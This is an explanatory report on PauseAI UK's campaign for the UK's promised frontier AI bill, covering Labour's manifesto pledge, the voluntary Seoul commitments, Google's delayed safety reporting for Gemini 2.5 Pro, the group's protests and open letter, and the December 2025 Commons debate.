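# PauseAI UK's lobbying of MPs for the promised UK frontier AI bill

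## What had Labour promised on frontier AI, and who is PauseAI UK?

The Labour Party won the British general election of July 2024 on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as Computer Weekly quoted it. These models are usually called frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. By December 2026 the promised frontier AI bill had still not come before Parliament. One of the groups campaigning on the issue was PauseAI UK, a small organisation whose larger aim is a worldwide halt to the development of more powerful AI. In 2025 it protested at Google DeepMind, gathered politicians' signatures on a letter accusing Google of breaking a safety pledge, and helped bring about a debate in the House of Commons.

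The important word in the manifesto is "binding". Suppose a company tests whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. If it has only promised publicly to give the government the results, it can launch the model and withhold them, and ministers and newspapers can do little more than criticise it. The company may reply that it always meant to share the results later, or that a one-page summary counts, and nobody has the authority to rule on the point. If a statute requires the company to hand over the results, an official can demand them by a certain date and, depending on the powers Parliament included in the act, fine the company or take it to court. A statute can also cover companies that never promised anything. It doesn't make the tests any good, though, unless it also specifies what companies must test for.

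### The voluntary pledges and the plan to replace them

In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where leading developers voluntarily agreed to open their models to testing before release. His government also set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a state body that tests frontier models by agreement with the companies that build them. AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which ran AI policy until Andy Burnham's government abolished it in 2026. Testing relied on developers to give AISI access, and three of the four major developers that had agreed to pre-release testing had not yet done so, according to an April 2024 Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

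A second set of pledges followed at the AI Seoul Summit, held on 21 and 22 May 2024 according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024). Some press reports wrongly put it in February. Sixteen companies, including Google, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, pledging to assess the risks of their models and be open about the results. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* also names the French developer Mistral AI and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute as signatories. More organisations had joined by February 2025. The commitments had no regulator and no penalty, so no one could enforce them. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, welcomed them but said, as quoted by Tech Monitor, that they "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

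Labour had held much the same view since Bletchley. On 2 November 2023, after Sunak said he would not "rush" to regulate, the party promised to make companies report to the government before training any model above a certain level of capability, and to require independent oversight of their safety tests, according to LBC's *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (2023). Silicon UK's *Labour Would Bring In Mandatory AI Safety Testing* reported that Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman, spoke the following February of moving "from a voluntary code to a statutory code". He repeated the point during the election campaign, saying at London Tech Week on 12 June 2024 that Labour would legislate to make frontier companies release their safety data. He reasoned that the law would hold existing signatories to the voluntary code's standards and bind new entrants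 to the market, according to Davies (2024) in *Labour promises to get tougher on AI safety*.

In February 2024, the Conservative government had also set out a case for "targeted binding requirements" on the same small group of developers, as the law firm CMS pointed out a week before the vote in *How might AI be regulated following the UK general election?* (2024). The Conservatives wanted to understand the risks better before they legislated, a condition that Labour's manifesto did not include.

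Within two weeks of the election, on 17 July, the King's Speech set out the government's plans for the new session of Parliament. It said that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. The official text of *The King's Speech 2024* (2024) names a bill in brackets after the preceding passage on employment rights, but names none after the sentence on AI. Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) counted more than 35 bills in the programme and noted that the government had stopped short of proposing a specific law on AI. According to GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer*, the government had pulled an AI bill from the speech at the last minute without giving a reason. One technology executive suspected that ministers "didn't want to upset their growth narrative", and an analyst at Eurasia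 Group, a consultancy, thought that limits on the number of bills per department might have kept it out.

Kyle, now Secretary of State at DSIT, revived the plan that autumn. According to Tech Monitor, he told a Financial Times conference in November that the voluntary testing agreements were working but needed legal force, and that legislation would come the next year. He gave the fullest account to a committee of MPs on 3 December, in the evidence session *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024). He said the bill would make the voluntary code statutory and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, so that AISI would not have "games played with it by any Minister of the day, including me". He told the MPs that none of them could go on television and justify leaving such a powerful technology to a voluntary code among the companies.

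Kyle was just as keen to reassure the companies. "I am not changing the voluntary code itself", he said, which Hersey (2024) reported under the headline *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law*. The plan was already much narrower than Labour's version of November 2023, which would have required companies to notify the government before a large training run. Kyle's evidence to the committee did not restore that requirement. As in the example of the two companies above, the remaining change was that someone would be able to enforce the same promise.

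### The delays of 2025

In January 2025 the government told the same committee that it would "shortly" publish a consultation on its proposals, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). It was still promising "highly targeted legislation" in a written statement on 3 February, available on Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records.

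Later that month The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill until the summer at the earliest because they did not want to antagonise the new Trump administration. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* cited three Labour sources for the delay and said ministers feared discouraging investment, particularly by American technology firms. One of the sources told The Guardian there were "no hard proposals in terms of what the legislation looks like", but another suggested a bill had been ready before Christmas, as Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* recounts.

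American pressure probably strengthened a reluctance to legislate that already existed. The several press versions of the Trump explanation appear to go back to the same anonymous briefing, so they count as roughly one piece of evidence. The explanation does fit the events of February, when the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, attacked "excessive regulation" of AI at a summit in Paris, Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the summit's declaration, and the government renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the science committee, said that her committee had asked the science minister, Patrick Vallance, whether American criticism of Europe's approach lay behind the missing bill. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reports her question and DSIT's answer, which did not mention Washington. The department said it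 was refining its proposals so that they would "incentivise innovation and investment", and would consult in due course. But people were already blaming the bill's absence on worries about growth in July 2024, months before Trump won his election.

In June ministers postponed the bill again, this time for longer. Kyle had earlier told technology firms that he would not produce a "Christmas tree bill", loaded with everybody's favourite extras, Computing reported. Ministers now planned a "comprehensive" bill that would also cover AI companies' use of copyrighted work, according to Hockley (2025), in *UK delays AI bill at pivotal moment*. The bill would not be ready before the next King's Speech, which Tech Monitor said could come in May 2026. This plan tied the frontier rules, on which Kyle had promised the companies almost no change, to copyright, a bitterly contested question in technology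 policy.

Vallance gave the government's best defence of the delay in the House of Lords on 21 July, in an exchange recorded on Parallel Parliament (2025). He argued that existing regulators know their own fields and should handle most uses of AI. He said a wider bill needed "due consideration" and that "it would be very wrong to try to rush this". Asked about European businesses that wanted a pause in the rollout of the EU's AI Act, he replied that the EU seemed to want to change parts of its law, and that Britain could end up with better rules if it took its time. He also thought AI was a global problem that Britain had to work on with the US and the EU. In November another minister, Baroness Lloyd, added that AISI had already tested more than 30 frontier models, a figure reported in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025).

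These reasons are stronger objections to a broad AI law than to the narrow one in the manifesto, though they are serious and the European example is fair. A medical regulator can decide whether a hospital may use an AI system to read scans, but it has no authority over how a developer tests a general-purpose model before release. The research paper *From Turing to Tomorrow* likewise reports that the British state governed how AI was used but not how frontier models were developed, and that the new government had promised to fill this gap but had not yet done so. AISI was able to test the 30 models because their developers allowed it.

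The argument against rushing was also weaker because the consultation had not opened. In January it was due "shortly", but by 7 July it was due "later this year", according to a written answer on Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). On 17 November Lloyd told peers that she could not confirm "the timing of any such Bill", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Debate* (2025). LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, an opinion piece from within the party, blamed "competing priorities". In January 2026 a Liberal Democrat peer complained in a Lords debate, carried on Westminster Brief, that neither the consultation nor a draft had appeared in 18 months.

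### PauseAI UK

PauseAI UK is the British chapter of PauseAI, a network of national groups that campaign for an international pause on the development of more powerful AI. Joseph Miller directs the UK chapter. When he began spending most of his time on it, around the start of 2025, he largely ran it alone, and its biggest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. Matilda da Rui has since joined as deputy director.

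PauseAI UK remains small. By Miller's account in early 2026, its staff and activities cost about £100,000 a year, all of it paid by PauseAI Global, which coordinates the network and gives new chapters their initial funding. The British group had been a division of PauseAI Global, but the network was turning its chapters into separate legal entities that raise their own funds, and PauseAI Global could support the British one only until the end of June 2026. Miller counted about 20 volunteers who worked behind the scenes for more than three hours a month, and perhaps 100 more who would fairly reliably come to an event if asked. These are the group's own estimates. At three hours each, the 20 volunteers would contribute 60 hours a month, less than half of one full-time job, though some no doubt do more.

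The group's main demand has little in common with Kyle's bill. It wants a treaty under which an international agency would decide when anyone may safely build more powerful AI, and any sufficiently large group of countries could veto the release of superhuman systems. It believes governments could enforce such a treaty because so few companies make the advanced chips that AI needs. Kyle, by contrast, wanted a law under which frontier companies would "continue to innovate", and he told the MPs in December 2024 that models from America and Britain needed "to get there first".

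PauseAI UK has two reasons for lobbying for the bill, even though it would not pause AI development. The group believes that rules short of a pause, such as stronger legal liability for developers, make AI somewhat safer. Working on such rules also gives a protest group a reason to talk to politicians and a chance to show that it knows the subject. PauseAI UK thinks its letter about Google's commitments established its voice in British AI policy. It also considers Britain a good place to start, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and the country hosted the first AI safety summit.

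PauseAI UK assumes that people differ in how much evidence they need before they worry about superhuman AI, and that progress in AI will itself make more of them worried each year. It therefore leaves most of the persuading to others and tries to organise the people who are already worried. It has two scenarios for success. In one, it becomes a lobby with 10,000 dedicated volunteers, enough to send 20 constituents to see an MP and to press the government for an AI bill. It now has 20 regulars, who would cover only one of the 650 constituencies. In the other, an AI disaster short of extinction brings a million people on to the streets of Westminster, and the prime minister agrees to open talks on a treaty.

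Miller estimated that PauseAI UK had about a 20 per cent chance of reaching 10,000 dedicated volunteers, counting anyone who gives five hours a month, before AI becomes powerful enough to transform society. That estimate assumed the money and staff the group had at the time. Miller put the chance at around 50 per cent with a staff of ten.

Asking for less than you want carries two risks. A government that passes a modest law can say it has dealt with the problem, and a group that spends its time on amendments may slowly forget about the treaty. PauseAI UK recognises at least the second risk. It says that campaigners face strong short-term incentives to water down their demands, and it counts its own name as a safeguard, because a group called PauseAI can't easily stop asking for a pause.

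## Why did PauseAI UK protest at Google DeepMind, and had Google broken its pledge?

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, by many accounts the best AI model in the world at the time, and published nothing about how it had tested the model for danger. That week, the Transformer newsletter article *Google breaks its promises* called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and concluded that only regulation would make AI companies behave responsibly. That summer PauseAI UK accused Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the voluntary pledges from the Seoul summit, and on 30 June it protested outside the London offices of Google DeepMind, the division that builds Gemini.

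### What Google had promised

The commitments have eight numbered paragraphs, and PauseAI based its case on two of them. All eight are in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy held by AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents.

In paragraph I, the companies promised to assess the dangers of their frontier models at every stage of a model's life, including "before deploying that model or system". The assessments should also consider internal and external test results, "as appropriate". The external evaluators could be independent testers, the company's home government, or other bodies that government considers suitable.

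In paragraph VIII, the companies promised to explain "how, if at all, external actors" such as governments, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks of their models, judging their safety frameworks (each company's own written rules on severe risks), and checking that the companies follow those frameworks.

Neither paragraph has a deadline, and the text does not define "deploying". It defines a company's home government as that of the country where the company has its headquarters. For Google that is the United States, so paragraph I did not oblige the company to go to AISI, the British government's testing body, in particular.

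### What Google published, and when

The dates below come from PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* and from the press, chiefly TIME.

| Date in 2025 | What Google did | What it disclosed about outside testers |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro with no safety report | Nothing |
| 3 April | Explained that the model was an "experimental" release | Nothing |
| 9 April | Had told Fortune that it tested the model internally before release | No answer to a question about AISI |
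| 16 April | Published a first model card | Nothing |
| 28 April | Published a fuller card | "Third party external testers", without names |
| Late June | Published a longer technical report | No names |
| 29 August | Replied to TIME about the open letter | Named AISI and three private testers, and said AISI got the model only after release |

The first card, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), contained little about the model's dangers. Its safety figures were five percentages from automated tests, such as a 3.6 per cent fall in violations of Google's content rules compared with an older model. Google listed the main safety limitations as refusing too many harmless requests and sounding "preachy". The card gave no results on biological weapons or hacking, though Google promised a report on dangerous capabilities soon. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy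 and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the document "meager" in a thread on X, which *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported the next day.

The results published on 28 April show why the delay mattered. Google sets warning thresholds well below the level at which it thinks a model could do severe harm. The 9 May edition of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reports that the version released in March had reached the warning threshold for helping with serious cyberattacks. The model had not reached the dangerous level, but Google thought a revision in the next few months might, and was speeding up its safeguards. The public had been using the model for a month before anyone outside the company could read this result.

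### Did Google break its word?

Google first argued that the model hadn't really launched. Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch on 3 April that the company releases experimental versions in a limited way, gathers feedback, and publishes a model card with the finished product. But TIME pointed out that Google had made this one available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users days earlier. If testing before deployment is meant to show whether a model would help somebody make a weapon, public access is what matters, and by then practically anyone could use the model. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, who signed the open letter, compared Google to a carmaker that asks the public for feedback when the brakes fail.

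Google's own documents also weaken the distinction. In a footnote to the May edition, Google explained that the "Preview" model in its April card was the one it now called "Experimental (03-25)". Google had therefore published a card for the experimental model well before the finished product came out.

The evidence doesn't establish that Google broke the letter of paragraph I, which requires it to assess the risks before release. Google told Fortune that it had done so, and in the April card it wrote that it had carried out its evaluations "prior to release". In the May edition, Google dropped those words from the corresponding sentence and wrote instead that tests on the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that 2.5 was unlikely to reach dangerous levels. This may be innocent redrafting, or it may mean that Google ran some of the dangerous-capability tests on 2.5 after the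 public had it, as Bankston suspected in April. Even then, Google could fairly reply that reasoning from the last model to the next is a way of assessing risk, and its prediction was right on this occasion.

Outside testing is a weaker point for Google. The company told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI and with "a diverse group of external experts" including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but that AISI received it only after 25 March. TIME reported no dates for the others, so it remains unclear whether any outsider tested the model before the public could use it. The phrase "as appropriate" probably protects Google, since it lets the company decide when outside evaluation is needed. The companies also promised "internal and external red-teaming" (attacking a model to find its flaws) without that qualification, but they set no date for it. Still, the commitment to outside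 evaluations appears in a paragraph about assessing risk before deployment, so the companies presumably meant the results to inform the decision to launch, and testers who get a model after launch can't affect that decision.

PauseAI accused Google of violating only the "spirit" of paragraph I, because the first safety report came late and omitted external testing. Those reasons did not fit that paragraph well, since it doesn't mention publishing reports. That duty is in paragraph VII, which promises "public transparency" but exempts information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. The better argument under paragraph I became available only in August, when Google admitted that AISI had received the model late.

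PauseAI also alleged an explicit violation of paragraph VIII, and here its case was much stronger. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported on 9 April that Google had not answered questions about whether the British or American government testers had received the model. Google could have kept this promise with a single sentence admitting that no government had been involved, because the paragraph includes the words "if at all". It could argue that the paragraph has no deadline and doesn't require a separate explanation for every model. But a promise to explain something surely covers answering when a reporter asks, and Google took until late August. On an ordinary reading, it was in breach of paragraph VIII for about five months, and then largely put the matter right.

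PauseAI UK's open *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) came out on the day of that answer. In it, the group complained to Google DeepMind's chief executive that Google had produced only a "minimal" card a month after release. The letter left out the 17-page version of 28 April and the June report. Its central complaint about government testers was accurate until that day, but a reader would have thought that Google had published less than it had.

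In April a Google spokesperson called the suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate". In August the company said it was fulfilling them and that its models "undergo rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI", as quoted by Nolan (2025) in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. Google described those checks as part of its "development process", but AISI's checks of Gemini 2.5 Pro evidently continued after the public had access to the model.

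### Why Google and not somebody worse?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who created AI Lab Watch, a website that scored AI companies on safety, disliked the letter when it appeared. He argued that a promise to report a model's capabilities publicly does not mean reporting them on launch day. He also thought Google was at worst the third-best company at publishing test results, far ahead of Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, and that most of the risk comes from models that companies use internally. After the campaign's defenders went through the clauses with him, he agreed that on balance Google had not fully complied, but added that maybe he just didn't care much about these particular commitments.

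Other companies also published safety reports that were brief or late, or published none. Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. xAI released Grok 4 in July and had still not published a safety report for it at the end of August. OpenAI published its report on Deep Research 22 days after launching the tool that February, the same delay as for Google's first Gemini 2.5 Pro card. It published no report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model".

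Miller told TIME that PauseAI UK was also concerned about other apparent violations, and had picked Google because it was close by. DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so British politicians have a reason to write to the company and British protesters can demonstrate outside its office. The campaign's defenders added that xAI and Meta already had poor reputations on safety, whereas few people knew about DeepMind's lapse. These are sensible reasons for a small British group to choose Google, but they don't make Google the worst offender. The campaign would have been fairer if the letter had mentioned the other companies.

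The two sides also disagreed about when reports should be due. One participant preferred a deadline of a month after release, arguing that a launch-day deadline would lead companies to rush their tests. The other side replied that the late report mattered mainly as a sign that Google had not done the thorough pre-release testing it had promised.

### The protests

PauseAI's first British protest was also at DeepMind. In 2023 Miller and a fellow campaigner, Alistair Stewart, set up a table outside the company's headquarters and handed out academic papers and chocolate brownies, according to Valentine Jones's *Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI*. By February 2025 the group could bring about 20 people to Parliament Square to call for a treaty to pause AI development before governments met at the Paris summit.

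PauseAI advertised its protest on 30 June 2025 as its biggest yet, with more than 100 people, but Business Insider counted about 60. They staged a mock trial of Google outside the company's offices in King's Cross, and their spokespeople raised concerns well beyond model cards. Loubser's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* reported that Louis Bergman, who had flown in from Philadelphia, wanted AI companies to face the kind of regulation that meat packers and hairdressers do. Tom Bibby, PauseAI's communications lead, thought it incredibly likely that everyone would die if somebody built an uncontrollable AI. Ella Hughes, the organiser, said politicians were "letting things slide". A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company would "continue to evolve our model testing and reporting".

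The formal demands were much more modest. PauseAI called on Google DeepMind to:

1. define deployment so that any publicly accessible model counts as deployed;
2. publish a specific timeline for releasing safety reports on all future models;
3. state, for each model, which government agencies and independent testers were involved, and exactly when they did their testing.

The demands would add a definition, a deadline and a clear duty to report on each model, all of which Google's existing promises lacked, though PauseAI presented them as asking Google to honour those promises. They do not require any outside testing before launch. An earlier wording of the invitation had asked Google to "conduct proper external testing before releasing AI models", but the later one asked only for timely reports. Google could meet all three demands and still give a model to AISI the day after releasing it,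 provided it said so. AISI later got access to Gemini 3 Pro.

Eight months after the mock trial, on 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK returned to King's Cross to march past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. This time it wanted the chief executives of the leading AI companies to publicly back a pause. Hassabis had already said he would support one in principle, and PauseAI (2026) asked the others to do the same. In July 2026, Hassabis proposed that developers share new models with an American standards body 30 days before launch, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*.

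About 300 people marched at the peak, five times the June turnout. PauseAI UK organised the march with other groups, including Pull the Plug, a new campaign against the harms of existing AI products, and not all the marchers were PauseAI supporters. Those interviewed for Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* talked about data centres, water use and the theft of artists' work as well as extinction. Pull the Plug put the day's total at 500, including a discussion meeting afterwards. PauseAI UK had found allies, but the turnout is a poor guide to how many people in Britain would march for a pause alone.

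### From a broken promise to a bill

PauseAI openly wanted the Gemini case to lead to AI regulation as well as a better model card. It wrote that holding Google accountable would help "to facilitate the passage of future AI regulation", and repeated this in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, the background document for the open letter. Miller also linked the case to regulation in TIME, saying that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and that it was time for "real regulation".

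Google published the test results and eventually named its testers because journalists and campaigners kept asking, without any law requiring it to. A defender of voluntary pledges could argue that this one therefore worked, though slowly. But that depended on people noticing and on Google choosing to reply, since nobody could make it answer in April.

Labour's promised frontier AI bill would have helped with only part of this. Peter Kyle had planned to give the voluntary code legal force without changing its contents. A regulator could then have demanded to know in April whether AISI had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. But unless ministers also tightened the wording, Google could still have decided for itself that testing by AISI before release was not "appropriate".

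## How did PauseAI UK lobby parliamentarians, and who became its allies?

PauseAI UK's volunteers started by emailing their own MPs. British MPs generally deal only with people who live in their constituencies, so a local voter has a better chance of a reply than a campaign office in London. In the summer of 2025 the volunteers asked their MPs to sign an open letter to Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind. The letter made the same three demands of Google as the June protest. PauseAI UK published it on 29 August.

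TIME, which saw the letter before publication, counted 60 signatories, as did Nolan the same day. MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025) still gave that figure on 1 September. The letter's page now lists 63 names. Judging only from the dates, three more politicians probably signed after the press had its copies.

### Who signed the letter

The 63 come from five legislatures. The letter doesn't give their parties, so the table uses the ones they belonged to at the time.

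| Legislature | Signatories | Parties |
|---|---|---|
| House of Commons | 14 | Green 4, Plaid Cymru 4, Labour 3, Conservative 2, independent 1 |
| House of Lords | 22 | Mainly Labour, Liberal Democrat and crossbench (no party), with two bishops |
| Scottish Parliament | 10 | Scottish National Party 5, Conservative 2, Liberal Democrat 2, Green 1 |
| Welsh Parliament | 7 | Labour 4, Plaid Cymru 3 |
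| Northern Ireland Assembly | 10 | Democratic Unionist 4, Alliance 3, Ulster Unionist 1, SDLP 1, People Before Profit 1 |

The signatories were politically mixed, including unionists and nationalists from Northern Ireland, the veteran Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne, and every Green and Plaid Cymru MP at the time. But only Labour ministers could bring in the promised bill, and just three of roughly 400 Labour MPs signed. No Liberal Democrat MP did. The 27 signatories from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures cannot vote at Westminster.

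Most of these signatories are members of the Lords, who have no constituents, so somebody must have approached those 22 in some way other than the emails to MPs. On the letter's page, PauseAI UK mentions only the emails. It doesn't say how many were sent, so there is no way to work out how many it took to win a signature.

The signatures are also weak evidence of support for a law. The signatories asked Google to act, not the government. The letter mentions neither the frontier AI bill nor a pause in AI development, and a politician who thought voluntary pledges were enough could have signed it in good conscience. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who campaigns on children's safety online, wrote in her supporting comment that "voluntary safety promises only work if they're transparent", which is an argument for better promises as much as for legislation.

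The signatories put their names to a letter that cites estimates by leading researchers of a 10 per cent or greater chance that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and calls for "immediate, serious action". PauseAI added an economic argument in the background document that was not in the letter. It argued that if AI could do nearly all work, a country's wealth would no longer depend on its people's skills, and their living standards might fall, as they have in some countries that live off oil or minerals.

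MPs who had not signed the letter also pressed for the bill. On 9 September one of them, the Liberal Democrat Sarah Olney, appealed to Liz Kendall, who had just replaced Peter Kyle as Secretary of State at DSIT. In PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill* (2025), Olney recalled asking in a written question when the department would publish its consultation on frontier AI. The answer described the government's general attitude to regulation but gave no date. She wanted ministers to give AISI a legal basis and the power to regulate the most advanced systems. This was much closer to Labour's manifesto promise than anything in the letter to Hassabis.

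### A film about California

PauseAI UK turned to legislation in October, when it held a screening in Parliament of Michaël Trazzi's documentary about SB 1047. The Californian bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The state legislature passed it in 2024, but the governor vetoed it after heavy lobbying by technology companies. PauseAI UK hoped the film would show politicians what a British bill might contain and how hard the industry might fight it.

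Miller estimated that the audience included two MPs, one peer and four or five parliamentary staff. Even a few staff may matter, since they often do the reading for the politicians they work for. Still, PauseAI UK had a much better chance of reaching MPs in a debate.

### The debate of 10 December 2025

That debate took place in Westminster Hall, where backbench MPs can raise a subject and a minister has to reply, but MPs can't vote on the policy. PauseAI UK says it proposed the debate, helped organise it, sent every MP a memo beforehand and drafted some of the speeches. Only an MP can apply for such a debate, and Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP for Dewsbury and Batley and one of the letter's signatories, secured this one.

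The official record of the debate, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), supports much of the group's account. Mohamed opened by thanking Miller and Jonathan Bostock of PauseAI for helping him prepare, and encouraged all MPs to read the briefing PauseAI had sent them. He also thanked a colleague and a writer who had published a book on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Nobody said whose idea the debate had been, so PauseAI UK is the only source for its claim to have proposed it.

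Miller believes that three speakers used the group's notes: Mohamed, the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake and Shockat Adam, the independent MP for Leicester South. This is close to certain for Mohamed and plausible for the other two. Adam told MPs how lobbying had killed California's bill, the subject of the October film. But he also said that the question was "not whether to halt its progression" but how to make AI safe, so if he was using the notes, he left out PauseAI's central idea of a pause. Lake came nearer than anyone to the group's main demand. He called for a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence until people can understand and control it, and for Britain to bring the United States and China together to agree one.

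Only two of the MPs who had signed PauseAI UK's letter, Mohamed and Lake, spoke in the debate, though the group later said that several had. No speaker mentioned the letter, Gemini 2.5 Pro or the Frontier AI Safety Commitments by name, although Google's broken promise had been the group's main campaign that year.

#### Who asked for the bill

Mohamed divided his speech into the good, the bad and "the potential end of the world". He began with AI that helps doctors read scans and went on to scams, job losses and the danger that developers might lose control of their systems. He said that AISI does essential work but relies on companies' good will, and that a sandwich has more regulation than an AI company. He urged the government to bring forward an AI bill with support from all parties, and suggested a select committee devoted to AI.

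Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP and former minister, made the most specific request. She asked for a timetable for the bill and whether it would include "mandatory ex-ante evaluations for frontier AI models", meaning compulsory tests before release, and transparency from companies about safety. She added that she did not completely agree with the government that AI companies were keeping to international agreements. No one asked outright for the voluntary commitments to become law, but Dodds came closest, since Google and the other companies had promised testing and transparency at Seoul. Her version would have been stricter than Kyle's plan to put the existing pledges into statute unchanged.

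Adam called for a comprehensive AI bill, independent oversight and a stronger legal remit for AISI, and said it was "profoundly disappointing" that the government would not introduce a bill in that session. Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrat technology spokesperson, asked when the bill would come. She also wanted an international AI safety agency, perhaps headquartered in Britain.

Ben Spencer, speaking for the Conservatives, quoted Labour's manifesto to the minister and accused the government of repeated delays. He complained that uncertainty was bad for public trust and business investment, but did not say that he wanted the bill himself, and he warned against copying the EU's AI law. He also thought it naive, at best, to expect hostile states to obey international rules on AI. This objection applies to both Lake's prohibition and PauseAI's treaty, which depend on rival powers keeping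 their word.

The MPs had heard differing accounts of what Kendall now intended. Spencer said Kendall had suggested to the science committee earlier that month that there would be no general AI legislation in this Parliament. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the committee, said Kendall had promised to legislate wherever there was a need but had not committed to an AI bill.

Not everyone favoured a frontier AI bill. Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat, argued that regulating AI as a technology was like regulating the wheel instead of the car, and that Parliament should look at how people use it. Mark Sewards, a Labour MP, described a chatbot replica of himself that a local firm had built to answer constituents. It wrote dating profiles on demand when its limits were loose, but tightening them made it hardly more useful than an ordinary chatbot. He had shut it down that month, but he wanted businesses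 to have room for such experiments under "proportionate regulation".

Most of the backbenchers had three minutes each and spent much of that time on other worries, including chatbots that give children dangerous advice, sexual deepfakes, phone scams that use cloned voices, and novels pirated to train AI. These are real harms, but a law aimed at a handful of frontier developers would do little about many of them.

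#### What the minister answered

Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, agreed with Wrigley. He said the government believed that the vast majority of AI "should be regulated at the point of use", and he pointed to existing laws on data protection, discrimination, competition and online safety. Asked about new legislation covering AI as a whole, he replied that "the Government do not speculate on legislation". Ministers had promised a consultation in January, but Narayan would not commit to holding one and promised only to keep Parliament informed about the timing of "any consultation" before any bill.

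Narayan praised AISI, whose findings companies use to strengthen their safeguards, but did not answer Dodds's question about compulsory testing. His praise was a fair defence of the institute's work, but it did not address Mohamed's complaint that AISI's access depends on the companies' good will. He responded to Lake's prohibition only by saying that Britain was working with its allies to "shape responsible norms for frontier AI".

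The government was open to some new laws on AI. Narayan mentioned a new criminal offence covering AI models optimised for child sexual abuse, and a review of the risks from chatbots. Both deal with particular uses of AI, which fits his general argument. Because so many MPs had raised chatbots, online safety and health advice, he could spend much of his short reply on those subjects and still be answering the debate.

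The MPs then agreed to the standard neutral motion that the House "has considered AI safety", which committed the government to nothing. The more useful result for PauseAI UK was its relationship with Mohamed, who later tabled one of its amendments to another bill and asked for its help with questions to ministers. Lake did not table the amendment, but he still answers the group's messages and seems willing to work with it again, according to Miller.

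### Did PauseAI UK reach the department itself?

No record has been found of PauseAI UK writing to DSIT or meeting its ministers in 2025. The evidence is strongest for the second half of the year, because the group does not appear in the department's lists of ministers' outside meetings for July to September (DSIT, 2025) or October to December (DSIT, 2026). It is also missing from the list of Kyle's meetings for April to June (DSIT, 2025). These lists leave out most meetings with officials, so a civil servant could have spoken to the group without any public record.

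Ministers did talk to people who worry about AI safety. Narayan met the Center for AI Safety, an American research and campaigning organisation, on 7 October, and discussed AI safety with Stanford University two days later. The following week he met OpenAI about "AI Regulation and AI Infrastructure". OpenAI, a frontier developer, thus had a chance to give the responsible minister its views on regulation eight weeks before he told MPs that he couldn't speculate about a bill.

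The imbalance extended well beyond one meeting. On the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author counted DSIT ministers' meetings about AI from late 2024 to the end of 2025. Google and DeepMind had 37, more than the 28 for all organisations outside the industry combined. Both writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI, another campaign for AI regulation, and were arguing for funding it. They concede that meeting companies is part of a minister's job. DSIT was responsible for both AI policy and attracting technology investment, so many of these meetings probably had nothing to do with safety rules.

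PauseAI UK's later exchange with Kendall was also indirect. In 2026 she argued that a pause would leave AI "to be exploited by other nations to their advantage". The group replied in a press statement, *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI*, in which Miller said that no serious advocate wanted Britain to stop alone. He wanted an international agreement and expected Britain, which had hosted the Bletchley summit, to lead it.

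### ControlAI's campaign for the bill

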